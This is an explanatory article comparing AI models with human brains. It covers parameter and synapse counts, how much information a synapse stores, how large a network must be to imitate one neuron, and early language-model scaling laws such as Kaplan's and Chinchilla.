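# Comparing AI systems with brains: why counting parameters and synapses misleads, and which measures work better

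## What is being compared: parameters, synapses, computation and tasks

Comparing an AI system with a human brain requires a quantity that both have and that bears on what they can do. People most often count parts. The largest AI models contain a few trillion adjustable numbers, a brain contains roughly a hundred trillion connections between nerve cells, and many people take the gap as a measure of how far machines still have to go. AI companies encourage this comparison. The People's Daily (人民日报), in *参数规模达2.8万亿，全球最大规模开源模型发布* (2026), quoted a manager at the Beijing company Moonshot AI who likened the 2.8 trillion adjustable numbers in its new Kimi K3 model to the neural connections in a human brain.

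Researchers also compare brains and machines by how much arithmetic each does, how long a task each can finish, or how much experience each needs to learn. All of these are proxies for capability, which is hard to measure directly.

### Networks, neurons and synapses

An artificial neural network is a long calculation that runs on ordinary computer chips. It consists of many small units called artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products plus a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. For example, with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of zero, the sum is −2. A common function turns every negative sum into zero, so a neuron using it would output 0. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

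Nearly all parameters are weights, and in the simplest design each connection has its own weight. The parameter count therefore depends mainly on the number of connections, not the number of neurons. If each of 1,000 neurons connects to every neuron in another group of 1,000, there are a million weights and only a thousand constants, one for each receiving neuron. This is why people compare parameters with the brain's synapses rather than its neurons.

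Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the biological inspiration for artificial neural networks to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that adjusted its own weights when its predictions were wrong. The science historian Matthew Cobb told the magazine that the 1943 scheme is "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired.

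When a biological neuron fires, an electrical pulse travels down a long fiber called the axon, whose branches release chemicals that other neurons detect. The junction where this happens is a synapse, and its strength can change with experience. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* describes synapses as contact sites that both transmit and store signals. A weight in an AI model also does both in a way, since it scales a signal and holds part of what the model learned in training, but it is much harder to say whether one synapse is equivalent to one parameter.

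An AI model's parameters change during training and stay fixed when people use the finished model. A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, backpropagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the software adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers then usually train the model further on tasks and conversations.

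Brains don't have separate phases for training and use. Synapses change as the brain uses them, and it isn't obvious what would count as a brain's training. Leo Kozachkov, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that researchers still debate whether to count only an individual's lifetime of learning or to add the hundreds of millions of years of evolution before it.

### How big each one is

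The standard figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that with so small a sample, the 95% range for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. Another team applied the same technique to five women's brains, and their data give a range of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Brain weight doesn't explain it, since the second-lightest of the five women's brains had the most neurons.

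Synapse totals are even less certain, because nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* describes calculating the total by multiplying the average number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halving the result, because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. Quanta Magazine gives the usual total of 100 trillion. With 86 billion neurons, that total implies about 2,300 synapses per neuron, which looks low for some parts of the brain. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* puts about 30,000 on a single large cell of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It also puts about 100 trillion spines, the small bumps where most excitatory synapses sit, in the cortex alone, which has only about 16 billion of the neurons. So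 100 trillion is best treated as accurate to within a factor of ten, and a true total two or three times higher would not be very surprising.

Developers know the exact parameter counts of their AI models, and so can anyone else if the model is open, meaning its files can be downloaded. However, most large recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing step picks a few of the network's many blocks, called experts, to process each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to Moonshot's own announcement, Kimi (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the active part at 104 billion parameters out of 2.8 trillion. The model's 2025 predecessor, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), has the same general design. So do Qwen3.8-Max, whose size Alibaba has published, and DeepSeek-V3.1, whose parameter counts are listed in *Beyond Query Memorization*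 (2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their leading models secret, so outsiders estimate them. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated size from factual knowledge, since storing facts takes up parameters. Li asked 93 open models of known size 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, fitted a line relating score to size, and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. This gives about 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

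Even that range may be too narrow. An earlier version of the same paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. The researchers Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found that it rounded some negative scores up to zero, which raised small models' scores, and that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. After correcting both problems, they got about 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5. They offered this number to show how fragile the method is, not as an estimate of the model's true size. Refusals also distort the estimates. Li's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus models fall from about 892 billion for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to the later model declining to answer more often.

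| System | Total parameters | Active per token | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | all | published |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 1.8 trillion | unknown | unconfirmed estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 671 billion | 37 billion | published |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | published |
| Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | published |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | published |
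| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | about 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2) | unknown | estimate by Li |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | about 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) | unknown | estimate by Li |
| Human brain | on the order of 100 trillion synapses | not comparable | estimate |

Larger models are probably already in use or on the way. The GPT-4 figure comes from *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), which also passed on a rumour that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 10 trillion parameters. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the same outlet, reports Elon Musk's statement that Grok models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters were in training. Rumours and executives' remarks deserve less weight than a model file whose parameters anyone can count.

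### Size, computation and ability

A system's size, how much it computes and what it can do are different properties, and most confusion in comparing AI systems with brains comes from using a measure of one as a measure of another.

Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's computing power is a rate, measured in FLOP/s. Estimates of the brain's computing power are usually in FLOP/s too, so comparing them with a model's training compute requires choosing a period of brain activity to count over.

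A model with more parameters can use less computation per token. Kimi K2 has nearly six times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it activates only 32 billion of them for each token, while GPT-3 uses all 175 billion. As a rule of thumb, running a network takes two FLOP per active parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, so Kimi K2 does less than a fifth as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3.

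K2 has more parameters than GPT-3 and takes less computation per token to run, but it took about ten times as much computation to train. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token, because working out the corrections takes roughly twice as much computation as making the prediction. Moonshot ran K2 through 15.5 trillion tokens in the first stage of training, which took 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For GPT-3, with some 300 billion tokens, the same calculation gives about 3 × 10²³.

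Wikipedia's *List of large language models* gives the training computation of the first GPT model, from 2018, as one petaFLOP-day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 185,000 times as much.

Observers have to test a system's abilities separately. One way is to give it an exam. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. Scores that high can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Another way is to ask how long the same work would take a person. Moonshot says that K3 reproduced a set of results in computational astrophysics in about two hours, work that would typically take an experienced researcher one to two weeks.

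Moonshot also says that K3, despite its size, trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The comparison with Fable 5 isn't clear evidence against size as a guide to ability, because Fable 5 has somewhere between 1.1 and 11.2 trillion parameters and could be larger or smaller than K3.

### Why forecasters want one measure, and how to test it

The human brain is the only working example of the general ability that many AI forecasts are about. A measure that applies to both brains and AI systems gives forecasters a target, so they can extend the trend in AI systems and estimate when it will reach the brain's level.

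Moonshot's largest model grew from 1 trillion parameters in July 2025 to 2.8 trillion in July 2026. If that pace held and one parameter matched one synapse, the company's largest model would pass a brain with 100 trillion synapses around the start of 2030. If the brain has 300 trillion synapses, the date moves back by only about a year. A more accurate synapse count would therefore hardly change this crude forecast, but the forecast would be useless if parameters and synapses are the wrong things to compare.

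Four questions help to judge the choice:

1. Can anyone take the measure on both a brain and a machine?
2. Among systems of one kind, does more of it go with more ability?
3. Does its meaning hold as systems change?
4. Did forecasts that people made from it come true?

A measure can do well on some of these and badly on others. Task length is easy to apply to people because it is measured in human working time. Training compute is harder to apply to brains, for the reason Kozachkov gave.

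Some estimates of training compute are derived from benchmark scores, which makes them poor evidence of how compute relates to ability. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* separates figures that developers reported from figures that Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI made some of its estimates, including the one for Claude 3 Opus, by working backwards from benchmark scores. When such estimates are plotted against benchmark scores, any relationship partly reflects the assumption used to produce them. Li's parameter estimates carry the same risk because they start from a test score. Figures published by developers avoid this problem.

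A measure's meaning can change over time, as happened to parameter counts with mixture-of-experts models. GPT-3 uses all its parameters to produce each token, while Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses about one in 27. Both counts are equally exact, but a trend line from one model to the other compares two rather different quantities. Benchmark scores also change in meaning, in a different way, as models approach the maximum score.

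The forecasting question is the hardest one for new measures, because a forecast counts only if someone made it before the result was known. A measure chosen afterwards because it fits the past hasn't yet passed this test, and one correct forecast may be luck. The synapse count does at least give a prediction that people can check before 2030. Kimi K3 has about 3% as many parameters as the brain has synapses, so if the comparison is taken literally, it and models of similar size should still fall far short of people at demanding intellectual work.

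## Counting connections: the case for it, and whether a synapse is worth a parameter

Learning changes both synapses and parameters. In 1894, the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed that brains store memories at synapses rather than by growing new neurons (recounted in Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024, *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*). Counting synapses and parameters is therefore a reasonable first step towards finding out how much a system could have learned.

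Converting a synapse count into a parameter count requires deciding how many parameters one synapse is worth. Most people who make the comparison assume the answer is one, without saying so.

### Hinton's comparison

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who did much of the early work on neural networks, used the counts to argue that AI might already learn better than people do (Hamilton, 2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*). The brain has about 100 trillion connections, while Hinton estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion. Yet he said GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person, and suggested that it may therefore have a "much better learning algorithm" than the brain.

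Many people instead take the same numbers as a sign that machines still have a hundredfold to go. Hinton's reading has the advantage of hardly depending on how many parameters a synapse is worth. If a model with a hundredth of the connections holds a hundred times the knowledge, it holds ten thousand times as much per connection. Even if a synapse were worth only a tenth of a parameter, the model would still be ahead by a factor of a thousand.

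The argument is weaker when it moves from how much GPT-4 knows to how good its learning algorithm is. Most of the brain's synapses help people do things like see, keep their balance and pick up a cup, rather than store the kind of facts GPT-4 can recite. GPT-4 also read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime, so it could know more than a person even with a worse way of learning. Hinton's figures are good evidence that language models pack facts densely into their connections, but much weaker evidence about how well they learn.

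### An estimate by brain region

A 2022 online essay dealt with part of this problem by counting only the synapses in brain regions that do the same job as the model. This requires the number of neurons in each region and the number of synapses per neuron.

Of the brain's 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion are in the cortex and about 70 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. A typical large cell in the cortex has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses. The estimate uses 1,000 because many cortical cells are smaller and have fewer, and because the aim was only to get within a factor of ten. That gives the cortex 16 trillion synapses. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the cortex is about 90 times the size of GPT-3.

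Anatomists divide the cortex into about 50 numbered areas, and the two regions most closely tied to language, Broca's and Wernicke's, cover about three of them, or 6%. The author estimated that these regions contain 400 to 700 million neurons, and therefore 400 to 700 billion synapses. (Taking 6% of the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives nearly a billion, so the published range is a little low on its own assumptions.) Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, had 540 billion parameters. The author concluded that language models were already within about a factor of ten of human ability with language. This was a bold conclusion in 2022, and it has held up rather well.

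The author applied the same method to other regions:

| Part of the brain | Neurons | Synapses, read as parameters | A model from that period doing related work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language areas | 400–700 million | 400–700 billion | PaLM, 540 billion |
| Hearing | 700 million–1 billion | 700 billion–1 trillion | Whisper, which transcribes speech, 1.2 billion |
| Vision | 3–5 billion | 3–5 trillion | Stable Diffusion, which generates images, 900 million |
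| Cerebellum | 70 billion | 500 billion–1 trillion | none |
| Whole brain | 86 billion | 10–30 trillion | none |

Counting neurons instead of synapses gives a very different picture of where the brain's capacity lies. The cerebellum has four-fifths of the brain's neurons but at most a tenth of its synapses. Nearly all the cerebellum's neurons are tiny granule cells with about five synapses each. Most of its other synapses belong to some 15 million Purkinje cells, which have 10,000 to 100,000 each.

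PaLM closely matches the language areas, but the hearing and vision rows show no such match. Whisper transcribes speech with close to human accuracy, yet the auditory cortex has roughly 600 to 800 times as many synapses as Whisper has parameters. For vision, the brain has thousands of times as many synapses as the model has parameters. The author suggested that machine designs may be more efficient for sight and sound, or that the brain may be solving a much harder problem. The second explanation must be at least partly right, since the visual cortex follows a moving scene in real time and a picture generator doesn't.

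But if differences in the task can shift the ratio by a factor of a thousand, the match for language could be a coincidence too. PaLM's parameters hold facts about chemistry and history as well as grammar, and people don't keep most of those facts in Broca's and Wernicke's areas.

The estimate of 10 to 30 trillion synapses is also lower than the usual 100 trillion, mainly because it assumes 1,000 synapses per neuron. Some anatomists estimate that the cortex alone has 100 trillion, which would make the figure used here for the cortex about six times too small. By the lower estimate, Kimi K3 has between a tenth and a quarter as many parameters as the brain has synapses. If only the language areas matter, its parameter count already exceeds the brain's synapse count.

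### How much one synapse stores

All these figures equate one synapse with one parameter. One way to test that is to measure how many bits of information a synapse can hold. A switch with two positions stores one bit, and a dial with 32 distinguishable positions stores five, because five switches can be set in 32 different ways.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, worked out how many distinguishable sizes a synapse can have. Synapses vary in size partly because of what the brain has learned and partly by accident, and these causes can't be separated by looking at a single synapse. The team therefore used the occasional cases in which one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite, the branch through which a neuron receives signals. Both synapses have had the same signals on both sides throughout their existence,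 so any difference in size between them must be accidental.

The researchers reconstructed a tiny piece of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, from electron microscope images. Including examples from two other rats, they had 17 pairs of synapses. The two synapses in a pair were nearly identical in size, with a typical spread of only about 8% of the average. Across all the synapses, the largest was about 60 times the size of the smallest.

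With an accidental spread of 8%, two synapse sizes have to differ by about 17% before an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. About 26 steps of 17% fit between the smallest synapse and one 60 times larger, which gives about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold matters little.

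Seventeen pairs from one part of the rat brain is a small sample, and later work has mostly lowered the figure. Samavat and colleagues, including three of the original researchers, reanalysed the same tissue with a method that doesn't need the threshold. They found 24 sizes, give or take about five. These store 4.1 bits, less than 24 equally common sizes would, because some sizes are more common than others.

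Results from elsewhere in the brain differ more. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports only five sizes, or two bits, in the dentate gyrus, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. That figure changed when researchers stimulated rats' brains in a way that strengthens synapses for a long time. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* reports that it rose from two bits to three within half an hour and was 2.7 bits after two hours.

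Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used published measurements from several mammals, including humans, to estimate that the volume and surface area of spines encode about two to three bits per synapse. The estimate is based on how much spine sizes vary, which sets an upper limit on the information they could store, and some of that variation may be unrelated to learning.

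In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022), Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues mapped 1,960 synapses among 334 neurons of one type in a mouse's visual cortex. The sizes fitted a model in which each synapse is in either a small or a large state, with continuous variation on top. In 160 cases, two synapses joined the same pair of neurons, often on different branches. The two tended to share a state, but their continuous variation was unrelated. If only the shared state records what the neurons learned, a synapse stores about one bit and the continuous variation is noise.

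That is hard to reconcile with the finely matched pairs in the rat hippocampus. Distance may explain the difference. Bartol's pairs sat a few thousandths of a millimetre apart on one dendrite, where local conditions may keep them alike, while Dorkenwald's were often on separate branches. The brain regions also differ, and the two-state pattern disappeared when Dorkenwald and colleagues included a wider range of cortical synapses. A fair summary is that the strength of a single synapse holds between one and five bits.

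A synapse may store information in its location as well as its strength. Brains grow new synapses and remove old ones, and *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts the choice of location as stored information. A synapse that could have grown on any of 1,000 neurons stores up to ten bits through its location, twice what its strength could hold. But ten bits is the most an observer could find by inspecting every synapse, and a working brain has to recover the information from the firing of its neurons.

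Adding up the information in synapses one by one may be a mistake. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* analyses a Hopfield network, a simple mathematical model of memory that recalls whole patterns, and finds that its synapses store information jointly, so the total isn't the bits per synapse multiplied by the number of synapses.

Computers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, and developers often round parameters to 8 or 4 bits to run the finished model. At 4.7 bits, a synapse is worth about 0.3 of a 16-bit parameter, or slightly more than one 4-bit parameter. Neither comparison is quite fair, because 16 bits is the storage space for a parameter, and training may put much less information into it. The 4.7 bits measured for a synapse is closer to what it can usefully distinguish.

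### How large a network it takes to imitate one neuron

Storage is only part of the question, because neurons also compute. If a biological neuron processes its inputs in a much more complicated way than an artificial neuron, counting its synapses misses some of what it contributes.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the smallest artificial network that could imitate it. They simulated a neuron in detail, recorded its responses to many patterns of input, and trained networks to predict each response to the millisecond.

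The researchers started with a textbook simplification called an integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, lets the total decay over time and fires when it is high enough. A network with a single hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly. They then tried a realistic simulation of a large pyramidal cell from the fifth layer of a rat's cortex, with all its branches. Imitating that cell took a network seven layers deep with 128 channels in each layer.

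The researchers traced most of the extra complexity to NMDA receptors. These channels in the synapse respond to the surrounding voltage as well as to the incoming chemical. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on the activity of neighbouring synapses, which a plain weighted sum can't reproduce.

That network had about 10 million parameters, but the number needed depends heavily on the network's design. If every neuron needed 10 million, the brain would be enormously larger than any AI model. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes far smaller networks that imitate the same simulated cell to the same standard. A general-purpose design with a built-in memory needed 266,000 parameters. The paper's own design, which has around 20 memory units that fade at different speeds, needed 53,000. A version that first sums neighbouring synapses, roughly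 as a dendrite does, needed 8,000.

The estimate of the same cell's complexity fell more than a thousandfold in three years. Every such estimate is therefore an upper limit that a better network design may lower. The simulated cell had 1,278 input channels, so the smallest network uses about six parameters per input.

There are reasons to think the true figure for people is higher. These networks all imitated a simulation of a rat neuron, and a simulation may leave out things that real neurons do. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, also review evidence that human neurons are more complicated than rat neurons. In the second and third layers of the cortex, a human cell can produce about 25 separate electrical events in its branches at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. Networks of every depth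 tested imitated the human cell less well than the rat cell.

A more basic objection is that many of the imitator's 8,000 parameters describe how that type of cell works, for instance how its branches combine signals. Experience doesn't have to teach each neuron this separately. If a billion neurons share the same machinery, a simulation of the cortex could store the description once and reuse it, with only the synaptic strengths differing from cell to cell. The estimate would then fall back towards one parameter per synapse. The argument is weaker if dendrites learn too, and there is some evidence of plasticity outside synapses.

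Complicated neurons could still be useful even if they take few parameters to describe. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built networks out of the 2023 artificial neuron and gave each network a fixed number of parameters. They varied how the parameters were split between adding neurons and making each neuron more elaborate. The tasks were adding two spoken digits and predicting the next character of Wikipedia text.

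Networks with a moderate number of fairly complex neurons did better than networks with very many simple neurons or a few very complex ones. When a layer could have four times as many parameters, the best design for the text task went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. These networks are tiny compared with commercial models, and the result may not carry over to them. But it means that two systems with the same number of connections can differ in ability because of what happens inside their neurons.

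### Chemistry, timing and reuse

A parameter has the same value every time the model uses it, but a synapse's effect varies from pulse to pulse. A weak synapse may release its chemical for only one in ten of the pulses that reach it. The chance of release rises or falls during a rapid burst of pulses, and the receptors on the other side open partly at random.

Bartol and colleagues calculated how this irregularity affects their 26 sizes. A synapse that releases its chemical one time in ten would have to average over about 1,300 pulses to set its size as precisely as they observed. That takes about 22 minutes at one pulse per second, or just under a minute at 25 per second, so a single signal can't convey all 4.7 bits.

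This lowers the worth of a synapse in the moment, but the same chemistry gives it abilities that a parameter lacks. Because a synapse can weaken during a burst of signals, its response depends on recent signals as well as the current one. Currents through NMDA receptors last for tens of milliseconds, so a neuron can combine signals that arrive at different times. Chemicals such as dopamine can change the behaviour of many cells at once. Describing a synapse fully would take several numbers, perhaps one each for its strength, reliability and speed of recovery.

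The 2022 essay argues that properties of this sort make little difference, because five extra adjustable properties per neuron add little to its thousand or more synapses. That argument works for properties of the whole neuron but not for properties of each synapse. Three numbers per synapse would triple the total, though that is still well under one order of magnitude.

A commenter in the online discussion *Parameter vs Synapse?* went further, arguing that a digital equivalent can leave out any detail that doesn't change when the next neuron fires, because that detail has no effect on the rest of the brain. The commenter suggested that one bit per synapse might be enough. This is a sensible test of which details matter, and Beniaguev and colleagues came close to applying it. They judged their networks by how well the networks predicted the timing of a neuron's output, and interactions between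 neighbouring synapses clearly affected that timing.

Reuse shifts the ratio of parameters to connections the other way, because many practical designs use one weight for many connections. An image network may detect vertical edges by sliding a three-by-three filter of nine weights across the picture. On an image of a million pixels, it applies the filter about a million times, so nine parameters account for about nine million connections. Language models also apply the same parameters to every token in a document.

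A synapse joins two particular cells in one place. The brain can reuse it over time but not across different parts of the visual field, so the visual cortex needs separate synapses for each location to detect vertical edges everywhere. This probably explains some of the large ratios for vision and hearing in the 2022 estimate. Counting each use of a weight separately would remove the mismatch, but the count would then measure how much arithmetic the system does rather than how much it can store.

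### Counts across animals and ages

If the number of connections is a good guide to ability, it should work for comparing brains before anyone applies it to machines. The broad trend is encouraging, since animals with more neurons generally seem more intelligent. According to the 2022 essay, the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain its size. A large primate brain has far more neurons than another mammal's brain of the same weight because primates pack them in more efficiently.

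Elephants and whales are a problem for the simplest version of this idea. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has only about a third as many as ours. Counting only cortical neurons is reasonable and would explain the elephant, but it wouldn't explain the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin whose cortex has an estimated 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human figure. Nobody has a test of general ability that is fair to both whales and people, so the whale may be cleverer than it looks. But it doesn't do mathematics or write software, the abilities that most forecasts about AI concern.

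The number of synapses per neuron is a worse measure. Researchers at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory compared 107 neurons from macaque monkeys with 81 from mice, taken from the same layers of the visual cortex. The mouse neurons had two to five times as many synapses, UChicago News reports. Monkeys have more synapses in total because they have many more neurons. Gregg Wildenberg, one of the researchers, said the result went against a "quiet sort of assumption" that more connections make an animal smarter.

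The team suspects that energy explains the difference. The brain makes up about 2.5% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and researchers believe that synapses account for most of the brain's use. When the team trained artificial networks under a similar constraint, the larger networks ended up with fewer connections per neuron. Energy may therefore limit brains to fewer synapses than would be most useful, and data centres have different energy limits.

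The arrangement of connections matters as well as their number. In computer reconstructions of the second and third layers of the cortex, human cells are much sparser than mouse cells but form more complex networks. *Of mice and men* attributes this complexity to the shape of the human cells' dendrites.

Comparing people of different ages is in some ways the cleanest test, because the species is the same. In parts of the frontal cortex, synapses are densest at one to two years old, when they are about 50% denser than in an adult. The brain then removes many of them during childhood and adolescence, even as the child becomes far more capable. The mix of synapse sizes seems to change much less than the number. In the human hippocampus, Karbowski and Urban found much the same spread of spine lengths and head widths from age 2 to 71.

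People who defend counting can accept all this. The number of connections limits how much a brain could learn, and a toddler hasn't learned much yet. Likewise, an AI model with a trillion parameters is useless before training. But this means the count alone can't show how capable a system is, which is what people hoped it would show. They also need to know how well the system has used its capacity.

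Even a perfect count of connections can reveal little, as the worm *C. elegans* shows. It has 302 neurons and several thousand synapses, and biologists published a nearly complete map of them in 1986. For decades afterwards nobody could predict the worm's behaviour from the map. It showed which neurons connect, but not how strong the connections are or whether they excite or inhibit. It also left out chemical signals that travel outside the synapses.

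### One brain, eight answers

Converting a single brain into parameters at different exchange rates shows how large the disagreement is. The brain in this example has 100 trillion synapses and 16 billion cortical neurons.

If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain has 100 trillion parameters. If we compare storage instead, with 4.7 bits per synapse and the usual 16 bits per parameter, the brain's synapses are equivalent to about 29 trillion parameters. A third estimate counts the parameters needed to imitate cortical neurons. At 8,000 parameters each, the 16 billion cortical neurons would take 128 trillion.

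The imitation figures leave out the rest of the brain, including the cerebellum, whose granule cells are much simpler. They are too high for the cortex because they treat every cortical neuron as one of the large cells that researchers simulated.

The last column assumes that Moonshot's largest model keeps growing 2.8-fold a year. One year's growth at one company is a poor basis for predicting later growth, and the dates only illustrate how the choice of exchange rate would affect a forecast.

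| Exchange rate | Parameters in one brain | Compared with Kimi K3 | Year Moonshot would get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, 1 bit per synapse | 6 trillion | 2 times | 2027 |
| Storage, 2 bits per synapse | 13 trillion | 4 times | 2027 |
| Storage, 4.7 bits per synapse | 29 trillion | 10 times | 2028 |
| One parameter per synapse | 100 trillion | 36 times | 2030 |
| Imitation, 8,000 per neuron | 128 trillion | 46 times | 2030 |
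| Imitation, 53,000 per neuron | 850 trillion | 300 times | 2032 |
| Imitation, 266,000 per neuron | 4,300 trillion | 1,500 times | 2033 |
| Imitation, 10 million per neuron | 160,000 trillion | 57,000 times | 2037 |

The highest answer is about 26,000 times the lowest, and other reasonable choices would widen the range further. Storing the shared machinery of neurons only once would greatly lower the imitation figures, and counting the location of synapses would raise the storage figures.

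The 2022 essay estimated 10 to 30 trillion, and its author expected to be wrong by no more than one or two orders of magnitude. The table mostly supports this. The storage figures, the one-for-one figure and the figure for the smallest imitation all fall within a factor of ten of that range. Only the two largest imitations exceed 30 trillion by about two orders of magnitude or more, and there is little reason to use them now that a network of 8,000 parameters does the same job.

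Whether that precision is enough depends on how far networks are from the brain's size. In 2020 GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about a hundredth of the author's total. Even if that total was wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the brain was still larger than GPT-3, and networks could still have reached its size with a decade or so of growth. People who thought a brain-sized network was a century away, or physically impossible to build, should have changed their minds because of the estimate, even with an error that large.

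The same error matters much more now. At Moonshot's pace, each order of magnitude takes a little over two years, so being wrong by a factor of ten in either direction spreads the date over four and a half years, and a factor of a hundred spreads it over nine. Kimi K3 is already within a factor of four to eleven of the author's total. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the exchange rate, so we can no longer tell from the count whether the largest models are smaller or larger than a brain.

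## Whether more parameters make an AI model more capable

AI models all have parameters, so we can compare their counts directly, without converting synapses into parameters. If the count is a good guide to ability, the model with more parameters should usually be more capable, and until 2022 most developers of large language models acted as though this were true.

### The early scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) studied pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. They found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase cuts it by about the same proportion, as long as there is plenty of training text. Loss fell in the same way with more training text and more compute. The curves were so smooth that a developer could train a few small models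 and predict how well a large one would do before training it.

A developer with more compute can train a larger model, use more training text, or do some of each. Kaplan and colleagues advised using the extra compute mainly to make the model larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

Developers broadly followed this advice. GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG range from 175 to 530 billion parameters, yet each was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Because the models differed mainly in size, it was natural to credit size for any improvement.

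### The Chinchilla experiment

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). For a fixed amount of compute, doubling a model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on. To find the best balance between size and text, they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

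In one set of runs, researchers fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes within each. At every budget, adding parameters reduced the loss (the model's prediction error) up to a point, then increased it. The smallest models lacked capacity, while the largest used up the budget before they had processed enough text.

The team also fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

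Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because no one can always guess the next word. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too few tokens. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term, so even a model of unlimited size would still have the third.

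Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, which works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did clearly better than Gopher on a wide range of tests, and also better than Megatron-Turing NLG, which had more than seven times as many parameters as Chinchilla.

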